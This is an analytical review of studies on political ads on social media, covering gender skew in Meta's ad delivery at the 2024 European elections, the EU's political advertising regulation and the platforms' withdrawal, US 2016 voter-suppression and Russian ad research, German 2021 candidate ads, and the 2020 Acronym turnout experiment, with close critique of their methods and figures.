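*Gender-based discrepancies in the algorithmic delivery of political ads on social media* (Bär, Corso and colleagues, 2026) covers over 110,000 ads that 453 parties and 968 candidates ran on Facebook and Instagram in the three months before the European Parliament elections of June 2024. The ads cost more than €23 million and produced over 7 billion impressions. The study includes 25 of the EU's 27 countries, so it can compare several populist parties with their rivals. It leaves out France and Portugal, which restrict political advertising before elections.

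The researchers used the PopuList, a database maintained by political scientists, to identify populist parties. These parties accounted for 25 per cent of the spending but only 21 per cent of the impressions, so they received about a fifth fewer impressions per euro than the others. This shows that the AfD's apparently cheap reach in 2021 was not a general pattern among populist parties. Because ad prices vary between countries, it doesn't show that Meta's system puts populists at a disadvantage.

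The study focused mainly on gender. Men accounted for 54.1 per cent of views across all the ads, counting each person once per ad. Populist parties' ads had a more male audience than other parties' ads in 16 of the 22 countries where populists advertised. The skew was especially large in Germany and Sweden, while in Estonia populist ads reached more women than men.

The researchers then ran a regression on ads that did not target one gender. They adjusted for:

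- the tone of the text and the visual content of the pictures and videos
- the ages the advertiser targeted
- the weekday of launch, how long the ad ran, and whether it appeared on Facebook, Instagram or both
- whether a party or a candidate published it
- how many other political ads were running in the country
- the country itself, which absorbs differences such as how many men use Facebook there.

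After these adjustments, men's share of views minus women's share was 6.2 points higher for populist parties' ads. This difference changes by twice as much as men's share alone. If an audience goes from 55 per cent men and 45 per cent women to 58.1 and 41.9, the difference rises from 10 points to 16.2, but men's share rises by only 3.1 points. The description in the paper's summary, a "6 percentage point higher male share", is therefore wrong.

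The researchers' own robustness checks support this correction, except for one figure. When they used men's share alone as the outcome, the estimates roughly halved, from 7.0 points to 3.5 for far-right parties and from −7.4 to −3.9 for far-left parties. But they again report 6.2 for populist parties. That cannot be right if the other numbers are, and it may have been copied from a version of the main analysis. About 3 points is the better estimate of the difference in men's share.

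The result is also less precise than the main estimate's confidence interval of 5.8 to 6.6 points suggests. Ads by the same party tend to resemble each other, so a thousand ads from one party provide less information than a thousand from different parties. Bär, Corso and colleagues write that they allowed for this, but several closely related models in their robustness checks have margins of error about ten times as large. The suspect 6.2 figure, for example, has an interval of 2.7 to 9.7. If the main result is that uncertain, the difference in men's share could be anywhere from about 1.4 to 4.9 points.

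Part of the skew was related to how the ads looked. The estimate was 6.2 points with controls for pictures and videos, and 8.5 without them. Those controls may remove some of the effect the study was meant to measure, because the platform's analysis of a picture can change who receives an ad, as the earlier test with near-transparent images showed.

A larger problem, in the opposite direction, is that the researchers had no data on targeting by interest, behaviour or job and did not adjust for custom or lookalike audiences. In Germany in 2021, nearly three-quarters of party ads used such options. If populist parties more often chose interests that are common among men, their ads would reach more men even if Meta's delivery system added no skew of its own. The researchers acknowledge that their data cannot establish what caused the skew, although they also write that delivery "plays a central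 role" in who sees political ads.

The share of men in the audience for far-right parties' ads was about 3.5 percentage points higher than for centrist parties' ads, while the share for far-left parties' ads was about 3.9 points lower. In Sweden, men made up 71 per cent of the far-right audience and women made up 56 per cent of the far-left one. Because there are populist parties on both the left and the right, an average across all of them combines audiences that skew in opposite directions. This suggests that the gender skew is related more to a party's ideology, or to the kind of people who already support it, than to its populism.

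### Gender and party support

The German study compared viewers' age and gender, and the European study compared only their gender. Meta's records do not give the political leaning of an ad's audience, so neither study can show whether parties' ads mainly reached their own supporters, which is what the 2019 audit tested.

Gender is a poor substitute for data on party support, because a small gender skew is compatible with either a small partisan skew or a very large one. Suppose that 12 per cent of men and 8 per cent of women support a party. In an audience that is half men, 10 per cent are supporters. Raising men's share by 3.1 points raises the share of supporters to only 10.1 per cent, so a gender skew of the size found in 2024 would hardly change the partisan make-up if it were the only skew. But Meta's system could also send an ad mostly to men and women who already support the party,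 with little change in the gender figures.

### The EU's rules and the platforms' withdrawal

The EU was meanwhile preparing to regulate both targeting and delivery. *Regulation (EU) 2024/900* (European Union, 2024) defines the two separately and states that delivery algorithms can have effects the advertiser did not intend. It was signed on 13 March 2024 and entered into force on 9 April 2024 (EU Monitor, *Regulation 2024/900*, 2024). Most of its rules applied only from 10 October 2025, after the European elections.

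Under Article 18, anyone who uses personal data to target or deliver a political ad online must have collected the data from the person concerned. That person must also have given explicit and separate consent to the data's use for political advertising. The article bans profiling with sensitive data, such as political opinions or ethnic origin, even with consent. It also bans using the data of people known to be at least a year below voting age. Users who refuse consent must still be able to use the service, without political ads.

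The regulation also requires much more disclosure. Each ad must come with information about the groups it targeted, the kinds of data used, how many people received it and any use of AI in choosing them. Researchers, journalists and political parties can ask for this information. Bär, Pierri and colleagues had suggested addressing delivery skew more directly, by showing ads to a random selection of the targeted audience. The European Parliament had discussed that idea, but Article 18 does not require it.

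These rules would have restricted the predictions that Meta's auction depends on, and the new disclosures might have let researchers distinguish targeting from delivery. Neither happened on the largest platforms, because Google and Meta chose to stop selling political ads in the EU.

Google announced its decision on 14 November 2024. In *An update on political advertising in the European Union*, Kroeber-Riel (2024), Google's head of government affairs in Europe, objected that the law defined political advertising too broadly for Google to identify it reliably at scale. She also complained that no reliable data covered every local election in 27 countries, and that key technical guidance might come only months before the deadline. Google's *Update to Political Content policy (September 2025)* (2025) added the ban to the company's advertising rules.

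Meta followed on 25 July 2025, according to Axios' *Meta will no longer accept political, election or issue ads in EU* (2025), and stopped delivering the ads on 6 October, four days before the law fully applied. In *Ending Political, Electoral and Social Issue Advertising in the EU* (2025), Meta objected specifically to the limits on targeting and delivery, which it expected to make ads less relevant to users. Politicians can still post for free, but they cannot pay Meta to show those posts to more people.

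### After the withdrawal

Most major political advertisers disappeared from the two companies' platforms, according to the European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), but some political ads still ran. The best-documented cases are from Hungary, which held a parliamentary election in April 2026. SEE Check's *The Consequences of Meta's Political Ad Ban* reports that the research organisation Political Capital found 181 political ads on Facebook in January 2026 from 14 candidates of the ruling party, Fidesz. Meta identified and removed only 19 of them. Arning's *To Ban or not to Ban* describes a pro-government group that launched 183 political ads, worth at least €200,000, on Meta's platforms after the ban. Meta eventually classified 84 per cent of them as political, but many had already reached large numbers of voters.

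Cyprus had a similar problem to Hungary's. Carolan (2026) reports in *EU Political Ad Rules Leave Elections Open to Foreign Manipulation* that Meta and TikTok repeatedly sold political ads before the country's election in May 2026, even though both platforms ban them. Some of the buyers were anonymous.

The withdrawal affected parties unequally because some had relied on paid ads far more than others. Denk, a Dutch party that mainly represents minority communities, had used Facebook to target people interested in Arabic pop music and Turkish television dramas. It lost that tool three weeks before a national election, according to Bloomberg Government's *Dutch Far Right Gets Unexpected Boost From AI, Political Ad Ban* (2025).

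The campaign group Who Targets Me goes further and argues that the far right gained. In *The AfD are the biggest winners of the EU's political ad regulation*, written after the 2026 state election in Saxony-Anhalt, it notes that the AfD accounted for only 2.75 per cent of political ad spending on the major platforms before the 2025 German federal election. The Greens spent about ten times as much, and the Christian Democrats and the SPD each spent about five times as much. Removing paid ads therefore took more exposure away from the AfD's rivals, while the AfD kept its large unpaid reach.

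The spending figures make it plausible that the AfD's rivals lost more exposure than it did. They do not show whether those parties lost votes as a result, which depends on how well the ads had worked and what the parties did instead. Hungary's election also complicates the claim that the withdrawal helps the populist right. Fidesz lost power after 16 years, in what UTS (2026) calls one of the first national votes after the ban. DW reported in October 2025 that Fidesz's challenger, Péter Magyar, had never bought political ads and already had a large Facebook following. The ban may help whichever party has the most unpaid reach, whatever its politics, but two elections are too few to establish that.

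As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published an estimate of how the withdrawal affected voting or voters' exposure to political messages. A simple comparison of elections before and after October 2025 could not separate the effect of the ban from everything else that changed. The data have also become worse. Google's archive lists no ads that broke its ban, so Arning could not establish how many had run on YouTube. Parties in the EU can no longer openly buy political ads from Meta, so researchers cannot repeat either of the two delivery studies at the next European elections unless the company resumes sales.

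## Estimates from election records: the United States in 2016 and Germany in 2021

Much of the concern about political ads on social media dates from Donald Trump's victory in the 2016 US presidential election. Liberini, Redoano and colleagues (2018), in *Politics in the Facebook Era*, cite an estimate that his campaign spent $44 million on Facebook ads between July and November, against $28 million for Hillary Clinton's. They also cite a calculation that digital media took 47 per cent of his media spending and 8 per cent of hers. The two estimates are hard to reconcile, because 8 per cent of Clinton's $252 million media spending is about $20 million, less than the $28 million estimated for Facebook alone. Trump seems to have relied more on Facebook than Clinton did, but that doesn't show that the ads won him votes.

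Trump's campaign reportedly also used Facebook to discourage some of Clinton's likely voters from voting, but the reports concern only what the campaign intended. Facebook had no public archive of political ads in 2016, so outsiders could not compare turnout among people who received the ads with turnout among similar people who did not.

Cambridge Analytica, a British consultancy that worked for Trump, had obtained data on millions of Facebook users through a personality quiz. Its executives claimed that psychological profiles let them tailor messages to individual voters. No published study appears to have measured whether the firm's work changed anyone's vote. Experiments on personality-matched ads test whether such tailoring works in general, not whether the firm's work in 2016 did.

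The ads bought from Russia are better documented. The Internet Research Agency, an organisation closely linked to the Russian government, posed as American groups. A committee of the US House of Representatives released about 3,500 of the agency's Facebook ads in May 2018. Dutt, Deb and Ferrara (2018) concluded in *Senator, We Sell Ads* that the aim was to sow division rather than to sway the election. They inferred this from how long the campaigns ran and how the buyers promoted them.

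Kim (2018) thought the ads aimed at Black users had more to do with the election. Between February and July 2016, the Russian buyers ran roughly twice as many apparently non-political ads as political ones, perhaps to find and recruit an audience. They later ran ads meant to keep people from voting for Clinton. In October, they aimed an ad about the world's largest afro at people interested in Black history and the civil rights movement. Five days before the election, they aimed an ad at the same group urging a vote for Jill Stein of the Green Party.

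The audience for Russian ads is easy to overstate. *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023) cites Facebook's estimate that 126 million users could have seen Russian content over two years, but most of that content was ordinary posts, not ads. An estimated 10 million people saw the ads.

### Ad prices as a substitute for exposure

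Liberini and colleagues could not observe who saw political ads in 2016, so they inferred it from ad prices. They assumed that a user will tolerate only so many ads. When campaigns start bidding for that user, the number of ads stays the same, but the price rises and campaigns take some of the slots that shops would have bought. A higher price should therefore mean more political ads.

Every day, the researchers collected Facebook's prices for audiences defined by state, demographic traits and political ideology. Some audiences always cost more than others, so they calculated a relative price:

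relative price = price of reaching people with a given ideology / price of reaching everyone with the same traits in the same state

Suppose that 1,000 impressions among women over 40 in Texas cost $10, and 1,000 among conservative women over 40 in Texas cost $12. The relative price is 1.2. If the price for conservative women rises to $15 by election week and the other price does not change, the relative price becomes 1.5. The researchers would treat that 25 per cent rise as a sign of a more intense campaign aimed at conservative women.

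They had some evidence that campaigns do move ad prices. Across 45 elections around the world, Facebook's prices rose by about 25 per cent in the last two months before the vote and then fell back. In the US, prices in a state tended to fall when the race there became less close.

Liberini and colleagues then matched these prices to 2,414 voters whom the American National Election Study had interviewed before and after the election. A voter first interviewed in September had more of the campaign still ahead than one first interviewed in late October. They treated the date of this first interview as random, and compared voters by how much the relative price for their group rose after it and how much they used Facebook for political information.

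In the 2018 version, exposure to Facebook ads raised the probability of voting by between 5 and 10 per cent among core Republicans, but not among Democrats or independents. It also made previously unaligned voters who used Facebook regularly at least 5 per cent more likely to choose Trump. Clinton gained nothing on either measure. Exposure may also have made male Republicans without a college education less likely to change their minds, but this result was only weakly significant. The researchers took it as some support for the idea that social media strengthens polarisation, though voters can stick with a candidate without coming to dislike the other party.

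The main findings changed between versions of the paper. A 2020 version of *Politics in the Facebook Era* reported lower turnout among targeted liberals and higher turnout among moderates. The abstract of the published version, Liberini, Redoano and colleagues (2025), instead emphasises vote choice, reporting that ads made Democrats less likely to vote for Clinton, and made Republicans and residents of Republican or swing states more likely to switch to Trump. Trump benefited in both the first and last versions, but because of different voters. Papers often change during review, but changes this large suggest that the results depend heavily on how the researchers analysed the data.

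The link between price and exposure is also uncertain. Liberini and colleagues acknowledge that they could not observe how many political ads anyone saw. The relative price they use isolates campaign activity only if no other advertisers pay extra to reach conservatives or liberals. A company selling hunting gear might well pay extra to reach conservatives, especially in the weeks before Christmas.

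The buyer also cannot be identified from the price. If conservatives in Florida became more expensive to reach, the cause could be Trump's campaign, Clinton's, a Senate candidate's or an outside group's. The 2019 audit also found that Facebook charged campaigns less to reach their own supporters than to reach their opponent's, so Trump could have shown conservatives many ads while paying relatively little for each.

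Interview dates do not solve confounding either. People interviewed earlier also had more time to see television ads, meet canvassers and read about the candidates. Prices rose most where the race was most competitive, and those places had more of every kind of campaigning. Comparing heavy and light Facebook users helps only if the two groups would otherwise have reacted to the rest of the campaign in the same way.

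In the title of a 2018 briefing, Liberini and colleagues claimed that reading political ads on Facebook had "helped Trump to win". The study does not justify that much confidence, because its estimates come from a nationwide survey of a few thousand people, while fewer than 80,000 votes in three states decided the election.

### Ads that discouraged people from voting

*Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout* (Kim, Dahlke and colleagues, 2026) used a much better measure of exposure. A survey company recruited about 13,500 people to resemble the US voting-age population. The participants installed a tool that works like an ad-blocker but records ads instead of hiding them, and it ran for the six weeks before the 2016 election. Two companies then matched the participants to state voter files, which record who voted but not for whom.

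The researchers classified 59,771 of the recorded Facebook ads as voter suppression, all from groups that had not reported their campaigning to the US authorities. Some of these ads called for a boycott of the election or gave false information about voting. Others promoted a third-party candidate or attacked a candidate of the viewer's own party. The definition is broad, since showing Democrats ads that attack Clinton is also a normal way to compete for their votes, and an ad that persuades a Democrat to vote for Stein instead does not reduce turnout.

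UW–Madison's *Research shows social media advertising suppresses voting in targeted communities* reports that the most heavily exposed minority users received four times as many of these ads as their white neighbours, and nearly ten times as many as white people in white-majority counties outside the battleground states. The gap remained after Kim and colleagues adjusted for income, education and party. They attribute it to targeting, and at least one Russian ad targeted interests such as Martin Luther King Jr. and Malcolm X. But the tool recorded only who received an ad, so Facebook's delivery system may have produced some of the difference.

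To estimate the effect on turnout, the researchers used entropy balancing, which gave some unexposed people more weight than others so that the unexposed group matched the exposed group on 35 characteristics, including income, party, candidate preference and past voting. After this adjustment, turnout was 65.89 per cent among people who had seen a suppression ad and 67.75 per cent among those who had not, a difference of 1.86 percentage points, with a confidence interval of about 0.5 to 3.2.

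Self-selection could still explain part of the gap. Kim and colleagues argue that it cannot, because people see an ad only if an advertiser has targeted them, but they overlook that Facebook chooses who in the targeted audience sees the ad. People who spend more time on Facebook also see more ads. If disillusioned Democrats were more likely to linger on posts attacking Clinton, Facebook would have shown them more ads attacking her, and they might not have voted even without the ads. The survey's 35 characteristics would only partly capture that disillusionment.

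The researchers also checked whether exposure in 2016 was related to turnout in 2012, which the ads could not have affected, and found little sign that it was. This makes it less likely that the exposed group contained more habitual non-voters, but it doesn't rule out differences that arose after 2012. Black turnout fell sharply between the two elections, when Barack Obama was no longer a candidate, and the researchers describe their adjustment for race as distinguishing only white from non-white people. If the non-white participants who saw the ads were more often Black than those who did not, part of the fall in Black turnout could be mistaken for an effect of the ads.

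The result also depends on the comparison group. Turnout was significantly lower among exposed people than among everyone else. But when Kim and colleagues compared exposed people separately with those who had seen other political ads and those who had seen none, neither difference was significant. Smaller groups give less precise estimates, so these results do not refute the main one. However, other political ads were associated with higher turnout, so part of the main gap may come from ads that encouraged people in the comparison group to vote.

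The estimate is also probably less certain than its published margin of error suggests. Someone who does not appear in a voter file may have stayed at home, or the companies may have failed to match them, so the researchers used a statistical model to fill in missing turnout. A simple comparison of yes-or-no voting records for the roughly 8,500 people in the analysis would have a margin of error of at least 2 points, which is larger than the estimated effect. The published margin is about 1.3 points, probably because modelled probabilities of voting vary less than actual votes do.

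Kim and colleagues write that the fall in turnout "amounts to approximately 4.7 million fewer votes nationally". That is about 1.9 per cent of all American adults, so the researchers calculated it as if every adult had seen a suppression ad. If a fifth of them had, the same effect would have reduced turnout by about 900,000 votes. The researchers compare their figure with a gap of 4.9 million votes between Clinton and Trump, but Clinton won the popular vote by about 2.9 million.

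The estimated effects were far larger in the most heavily targeted groups. Among non-white people in minority counties of battleground states, turnout was 17.3 percentage points lower for those who had seen the ads. An effect of that size from a few weeks of Facebook ads would be extraordinary. The researchers acknowledge that the estimates for some subgroups are imprecise and caution against drawing firm causal conclusions from observational data. The study is good evidence that these ads reached minority voters disproportionately, but much weaker evidence that the ads kept them from voting.

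### Russian posts on Twitter

Eady and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between exposure to posts from Russian accounts on Twitter and voting in the same election. These were ordinary posts rather than paid, targeted ads, and most reached users because an account they followed had retweeted them. The study therefore cannot show whether the Facebook ads worked.

The researchers surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users repeatedly from April 2016 until after the election. They collected 1.2 billion posts from the accounts these people followed and identified those from accounts Twitter had linked to foreign governments. This measures potential exposure, since the researchers could not tell which posts a user had read.

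One per cent of the users accounted for 70 per cent of the exposure to Russian accounts. People who called themselves strong Republicans saw about nine times as many posts from these accounts as Democrats or independents did, so the posts mostly reached people who already favoured Trump. In the last month of the campaign, the average user's feed contained about 4 Russian posts a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians.

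Eady and colleagues compared each person's preference in April with their later vote, which controls for fixed differences between people. Exposure was associated with a fall of 0.18 percentage points in support for Trump (90 per cent confidence interval from a fall of 1.15 points to a rise of 0.78). This rules out a large average effect among these users, but not one as large as Trump's margins in Michigan (0.27 points), Pennsylvania (0.72) or Wisconsin (0.77). Only about a fifth of American adults used Twitter, however, so any effect on the whole electorate would have been smaller.

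The researchers also found no sign that exposure increased polarisation, which they measured by asking people how far apart Clinton and Trump stood on eight issues. This measures the perceived distance between the candidates, rather than affective or issue polarisation, because someone can see the candidates as far apart without disliking either of them.

The Twitter and Facebook findings are compatible. The Twitter posts mostly reached committed Republicans, while the Facebook ads in the turnout study disproportionately reached minority voters in close states. The teams also measured outcomes differently, one using voter files and the other using survey responses.

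### Candidates' ads and votes in Germany

By 2021, researchers could get a direct count of impressions from Meta's Ad Library. Bär, Pröllochs and Feuerriegel (2025), in *The role of social media ads for election outcomes*, used the library to study all 1,785 candidates who ran for Germany's six main parties in the country's 299 constituencies. From late April to election day, the candidates' 21,641 ads on Facebook and Instagram cost about €1.4 million and received about 126 million impressions.

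German voters cast one vote for a local candidate and a second for a party. The researchers studied the first vote, and related each candidate's result to their impressions with a regression. In simplified form:

ln(candidate's votes / abstentions) = β × impressions + controls + party effect + constituency effect

Because of the logarithm, β measures a relative change, and dividing by abstentions lets the model compare candidates who are competing for the same voters. The estimate of β was 0.021 for an increase of one standard deviation, about 200,000 impressions. The model therefore predicts that a candidate with that many more impressions will win 2.1 per cent more votes if abstentions stay the same. A candidate with 24,000 votes would gain about 500, or about 0.3 percentage points in a constituency where some 155,000 people vote.

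An impression cost about 1 cent, so 200,000 of them cost about €2,000, or €4 for each extra vote. Even if the ads caused the whole difference, the confidence interval for β runs from 0.011 to 0.030, so each extra vote could have cost between about €3 and €8.

The main threat to the study is that stronger candidates may buy more ads. Candidates who advertised were more likely to be incumbents, had larger budgets and spent more time on their campaigns. The researchers adjusted for these differences, and for the size of the campaign team and the use of professional consultants. They also used two sets of **fixed effects**, which give every party and every constituency its own baseline. The party baselines account for anything that helped all Social Democrats equally, such as a popular leader, and the constituency baselines account for local conditions such as unemployment.

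These baselines cannot account for a Social Democrat who is unusually popular in her own constituency, so Bär and colleagues also controlled for the party's share of the second vote in the constituency and the result there in 2017. The second vote is particularly useful because it shows how many of the same voters supported her party that day. The regression therefore comes close to testing whether candidates with more ads ran further ahead of their parties. If a candidate's ads also win votes for her party, controlling for the second vote removes part of the ads' effect, and the estimate is too low.

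But candidates outperform their parties for many reasons, and some of those reasons also lead to more advertising. An energetic candidate may buy ads, visit village fairs and answer letters. The researchers took their data on effort from a survey of candidates and replaced missing answers with the median, so adjusting for effort does little for candidates who did not answer.

Meta's auction is another possible source of confounding, because a well-liked candidate may get more impressions for the same money. If that explained the result, spending should predict votes less well than impressions do. The estimates were close, at 0.018 for spending and 0.021 for impressions, so cheaper delivery for popular candidates is probably not the main explanation. The number of ads predicted votes about equally well (0.017), which is consistent with advertising having a real effect but also with it being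 a sign of an active campaign.

The measure of exposure is inexact. Bär and colleagues counted every impression in a candidate's home state, including those shown to people in other constituencies, who could not vote for the candidate. They also counted only ads linked to a candidate, which were a small part of the parties' advertising. If a party concentrated its own ads where its candidates were advertising, the estimated effect of the candidates' ads would include the effect of the party's ads.

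The margin of error is also uncertain, because the researchers adjusted it for similarities among candidates of the same party, and that adjustment is unreliable with only six parties. The estimate remained statistically significant when they grouped candidates by constituency instead.

### The instrument and the sensitivity analysis

One way to avoid confounding is to use an **instrument**, something that changes how much a candidate advertises but has no other connection with the election result. Studies of television ads have used the previous year's advertising prices as an instrument. Bär and colleagues thought this would not work on social media, where prices vary between advertisers and may therefore depend on the candidate.

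The researchers considered using the ads of candidates in neighbouring constituencies as an instrument instead, but left it out of their main analysis because they concluded that they could not meet the strict conditions. A neighbour's advertising should be unrelated to a candidate's own qualities, since voters cannot choose candidates from other constituencies. But neighbouring candidates may share a regional party organisation, and a local issue that helps one may help the other. In either case, the neighbour's ads would be related to the result for reasons other than advertising.

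They turned to a **sensitivity analysis**, using a method that Cinelli and Hazlett published in 2020. It does not remove confounding. It calculates how strongly an unmeasured factor would have to be related to both advertising and votes, after all the controls, to reduce the estimated effect to zero. Applied to the published figures, the method's formula gives a threshold of very roughly 11 per cent. A hidden factor that explained 11 per cent of the remaining variation in impressions, and 11 per cent of the remaining variation in votes, could account for the entire result. (This is approximate because the formula assumes an ordinary margin of error, and the published one includes the correction for party.)

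To judge whether such a factor is plausible, Bär and colleagues compared it with factors they had measured, and report that even one three times as strong as incumbency, or as their measures of quality and effort, would not explain the result away. This is reassuring only if the measured factors are strongly related to votes in the regression, since three times a weak relationship can still be weak. The regression already includes the party's vote and the previous result, which reflect much of an incumbent's advantage, so the rest of that advantage may be only weakly related to votes. Filling in missing survey answers with the median would also make effort look less important than it is.

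A candidate's local popularity is the most obvious hidden factor that might be stronger. The estimate remained positive and significant when the researchers controlled for how often the media mentioned each candidate, along with age, gender, occupation and opponents' spending. These checks make the association harder to dismiss, but they don't justify the paper's statement that online political advertising "significantly influences election outcomes".

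Bär and colleagues also calculated that 500 more votes for the runner-up would have changed the winner in 12 constituencies. This number reflects how close those races were, and it assumes that the winner would not have responded with more ads. Germany's second vote largely determines how many seats each party gets, so a different local winner would usually have changed who sat in parliament more than how many seats each party held.

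Other research on the 2021 election shows how hard it is to separate the effect of ads from that of a candidate's other online activity. *Social media campaigning and voter behavior* (Aziz and Bischoff, 2025) cites a study by Kelm and colleagues in which candidates with a social media profile won more votes than those without one. A profile is free, so either unpaid posts win votes or the candidates who create profiles differ from the others in ways that affect their vote. Either could also inflate the estimated effect of ads.

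Aziz and Bischoff studied unpaid posts. They compared the voting intentions of more than 14,000 Germans with how much each party had posted in the respondent's state over the previous two days, and found that support for a party was higher after it had posted more. Because this period was so short, lasting differences between candidates are less likely to explain the result. But parties may post more when the news favours them, and the researchers accept that they could not rule out every problem of this kind. They add that COVID-19 restrictions had largely prevented face-to-face campaigning, so online campaigning may have mattered more in 2021 than usual.

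Controlling where ads run avoids many of these problems. Wimmer and Vollmer did this with a German grassroots organisation that ran Facebook ads against the AfD in some areas and not in others. The ads had no significant effect on the AfD's vote share or on turnout. The researchers attribute this partly to the campaign's limited reach, but a second experiment, held online, also found no change in individuals' attitudes or behaviour. Ads against a party may work differently from ads for a local candidate, so these results do not directly contradict the estimate of €4 a vote.

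## The 2020 Acronym experiment on digital ads and turnout

Random assignment avoids the confounding that weakens studies of election records. Acronym, a left-leaning American non-profit organisation, built a randomised experiment into its campaign before the 2020 presidential election. It spent $8.9 million over eight months on ads meant to turn voters against Donald Trump and towards Joe Biden, and randomly assigned some voters to a control group that was not meant to see them. The ads ran in five battleground states (Arizona, Michigan, North Carolina, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin) on Facebook, Instagram and Outbrain, a network that places ads on other websites.

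Acronym wanted to know whether its programme worked. In *A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment* (2023), Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues, who helped run the experiment, compared how many people in each group voted.

The campaign used 536 different ads. Some were ordinary political videos, and others were "promoted news", published news articles that Acronym paid to put into people's feeds under the outlet's own name. The early ads mostly attacked Trump, and the later ones also praised Biden.

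### Choosing the two groups

In February 2020, Acronym took the voter files of the five states, which listed 31.1 million registered voters. It drew a random sample of 700,000 from the whole list, then further random samples of young voters, Black voters, Latino voters and women. Anyone in any of these samples went into the control group of about 2.5 million people. The other 28.7 million were eligible for the ads.

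The extra draws gave some people a much higher chance of being assigned to the control group. Among the voters the researchers analysed, the chance was 37 per cent for Black women aged 18 to 24, but only about 2 per cent for men over 34 who were neither Black nor Latino. A simple comparison of the groups would therefore mix the effect of the ads with differences in age, race and gender. To correct for this, the researchers weighted each person by the inverse of their chance of being assigned to their group. In the control group, each of those older men counts as about 45 people, and each of the young Black women as fewer than three.

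Acronym advertised only to the voters among the 28.7 million whom it considered persuadable, based on scores from 0 to 100 that estimated each person's likely behaviour. Voters had to score between 30 and 70 for supporting Trump and between 20 and 80 for voting in a presidential election. From July, Acronym also dropped people who scored high for both political attention and education. The researchers applied the same filters to the control group so that the two groups remained comparable.

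A bigger problem was that Acronym had saved the list of control voters but not the full list of treated ones. When the researchers tried to rebuild the missing list, the two groups no longer matched, so they used a partial list that an employee happened to have saved in February. It covered voters aged 18 to 55 with low education scores, which left 1,711,547 people in the treatment group and 287,735 in the control group.

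In this smaller sample, the groups had been alike before the campaign on 20 of 22 traits. (The paper says 21 traits, one of five errors corrected in *Errata for A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment*. None of the corrections changes a conclusion.) Both exceptions concerned Trump support, which is a concern because the main finding depends on it. But 22 comparisons should produce about one false positive by chance, and neither difference stayed significant after the researchers adjusted for the number of tests. The loss of data probably didn't undermine the random assignment, though the results do not cover anyone over 55.

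### Reaching the voters

Acronym uploaded the treated voters' details to Facebook as a custom audience. Facebook reported matching about 60 per cent of them to accounts but did not reveal which ones. Between March and election day, the average matched voter received 754 impressions, or about three a day. This cost $4.46 per matched voter, based on an audience of 1,993,216 people (misprinted in the paper as "1,993,216 million"). That figure is an estimate of everyone Facebook matched, including people missing from the saved list, so it is close to the number of voters analysed only by coincidence.

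Some of the matches were wrong. Aggarwal and colleagues' supplement describes surveys of people recruited through such audiences. The ages they gave agreed with the voter file about 80 per cent of the time overall, but only about 60 per cent for younger voters. So some people in the control group probably received ads meant for somebody else.

The researchers compared everyone assigned to the ads with everyone in the control group, whether or not the ads had reached them. This comparison preserves the benefit of random assignment but dilutes the estimated effect because about 40 per cent of the treatment group could not have received the ads on Facebook.

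### Opposite effects and a zero average

On average, eight months of ads barely changed how many people voted. Turnout was 54.6 per cent in both groups after weighting. After adjustment for past voting and for the scores, the ads lowered turnout by an estimated 0.06 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.12. The standard error measures how far an estimate typically strays from the truth by chance. A 95 per cent confidence interval extends about two standard errors either side of the estimate, which here gives a range from −0.30 to +0.17 points.

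To check whether that average hid differential mobilisation, Aggarwal and colleagues split the voters into four groups by their Trump-support score:

| Trump-support score | Voters | Estimated effect on turnout | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30–40 (Biden leaners) | 522,918 | +0.4 points | 0.11 |
| 40–50 | 485,371 | −0.2 points | 0.38 |
| 50–60 | 478,333 | −0.1 points | 0.77 |
| 60–70 (Trump leaners) | 512,660 | −0.3 points | 0.17 |

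If Acronym had targeted everyone in the table and these estimates were exactly right, the ads would have added about 2,100 voters among the Biden leaners and removed about 1,500 among the Trump leaners and 1,400 in the two middle groups. Total turnout would have fallen by about 900 people out of two million, but the electorate would have become slightly more favourable to Biden.

The effects on Biden leaners and Trump leaners differed by 0.7 points (p = 0.036). If the ads had affected both groups equally, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 3.6 per cent of the time.

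### How strong the evidence for differential mobilisation is

That gap is the main evidence that the ads mobilised one side and demobilised the other, but it is fragile. Its confidence interval runs from almost zero to 1.4 points, and neither group's effect was statistically significant. Without the adjustments for past voting and the scores, the gap is the same size but falls just short of significance at the usual 5% level (p = 0.053).

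It also leaves out half of the voters. Those who scored 40 to 50 leaned slightly towards Biden, but the ads seem if anything to have made them less likely to vote. Comparing everyone below 50 with everyone above it shrinks the gap to about 0.3 points. The researchers also used the full range of scores to test whether the effect on turnout fell steadily as support for Trump rose. The estimated effect did fall, but the result again narrowly missed significance (p = 0.068).

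In November 2020, before they had any voting data, the researchers published a plan to compare registered Democrats with registered Republicans. But party registration was missing for 72 per cent of the sample, so in December they added the comparison by Trump support. By then they had seen the early-voting data, though not final turnout, so their choice of comparison was not entirely blind. This matters because the gap later proved to be widest among early votes.

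The original comparison gives the finding some support. Turnout rose by 0.8 points among registered Democrats (p = 0.11) and fell by 1.0 point among registered Republicans (p = 0.045). The gap is about 1.8 points, with a standard error of about 0.7, which is unlikely to be chance alone. But the gap comes from only 13 per cent of the sample, and the researchers also examined several other subgroups, so it calls for caution. Still, two overlapping ways of dividing the voters give results in the same direction. The ads probably moved turnout in opposite directions, by less than a point for most people.

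The early-voting result looks stronger. The gap between Biden leaners and Trump leaners was 1.0 point in early voting (p = 0.003), while the gap in in-person voting on election day was 0.3 points in the opposite direction and not significant. Aggarwal and colleagues had not planned this analysis and call it exploratory. They suggest that Acronym's early start helped because its ads reached people before other campaigns filled their feeds. According to the corrected figures, Acronym's spending peaked in February, with July close behind. But the ads may also have led some Biden leaners to vote early instead of on election day. That would widen the early-voting gap without adding votes, so the 0.7-point gap in total turnout is the better measure.

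### What turnout cannot reveal

Acronym mainly aimed to persuade voters, but the experiment could not measure persuasion from voter files. If the ads persuaded a Trump leaner to vote for Biden, that person would appear in the data as having voted, just as they would have without the ads.

Aggarwal and colleagues consider two explanations for the turnout effects plausible. The ads may have made some Trump leaners think so badly of him that they did not vote. Or the ads may have dampened Trump leaners' enthusiasm and raised that of Biden leaners, without changing anyone's opinion of Trump.

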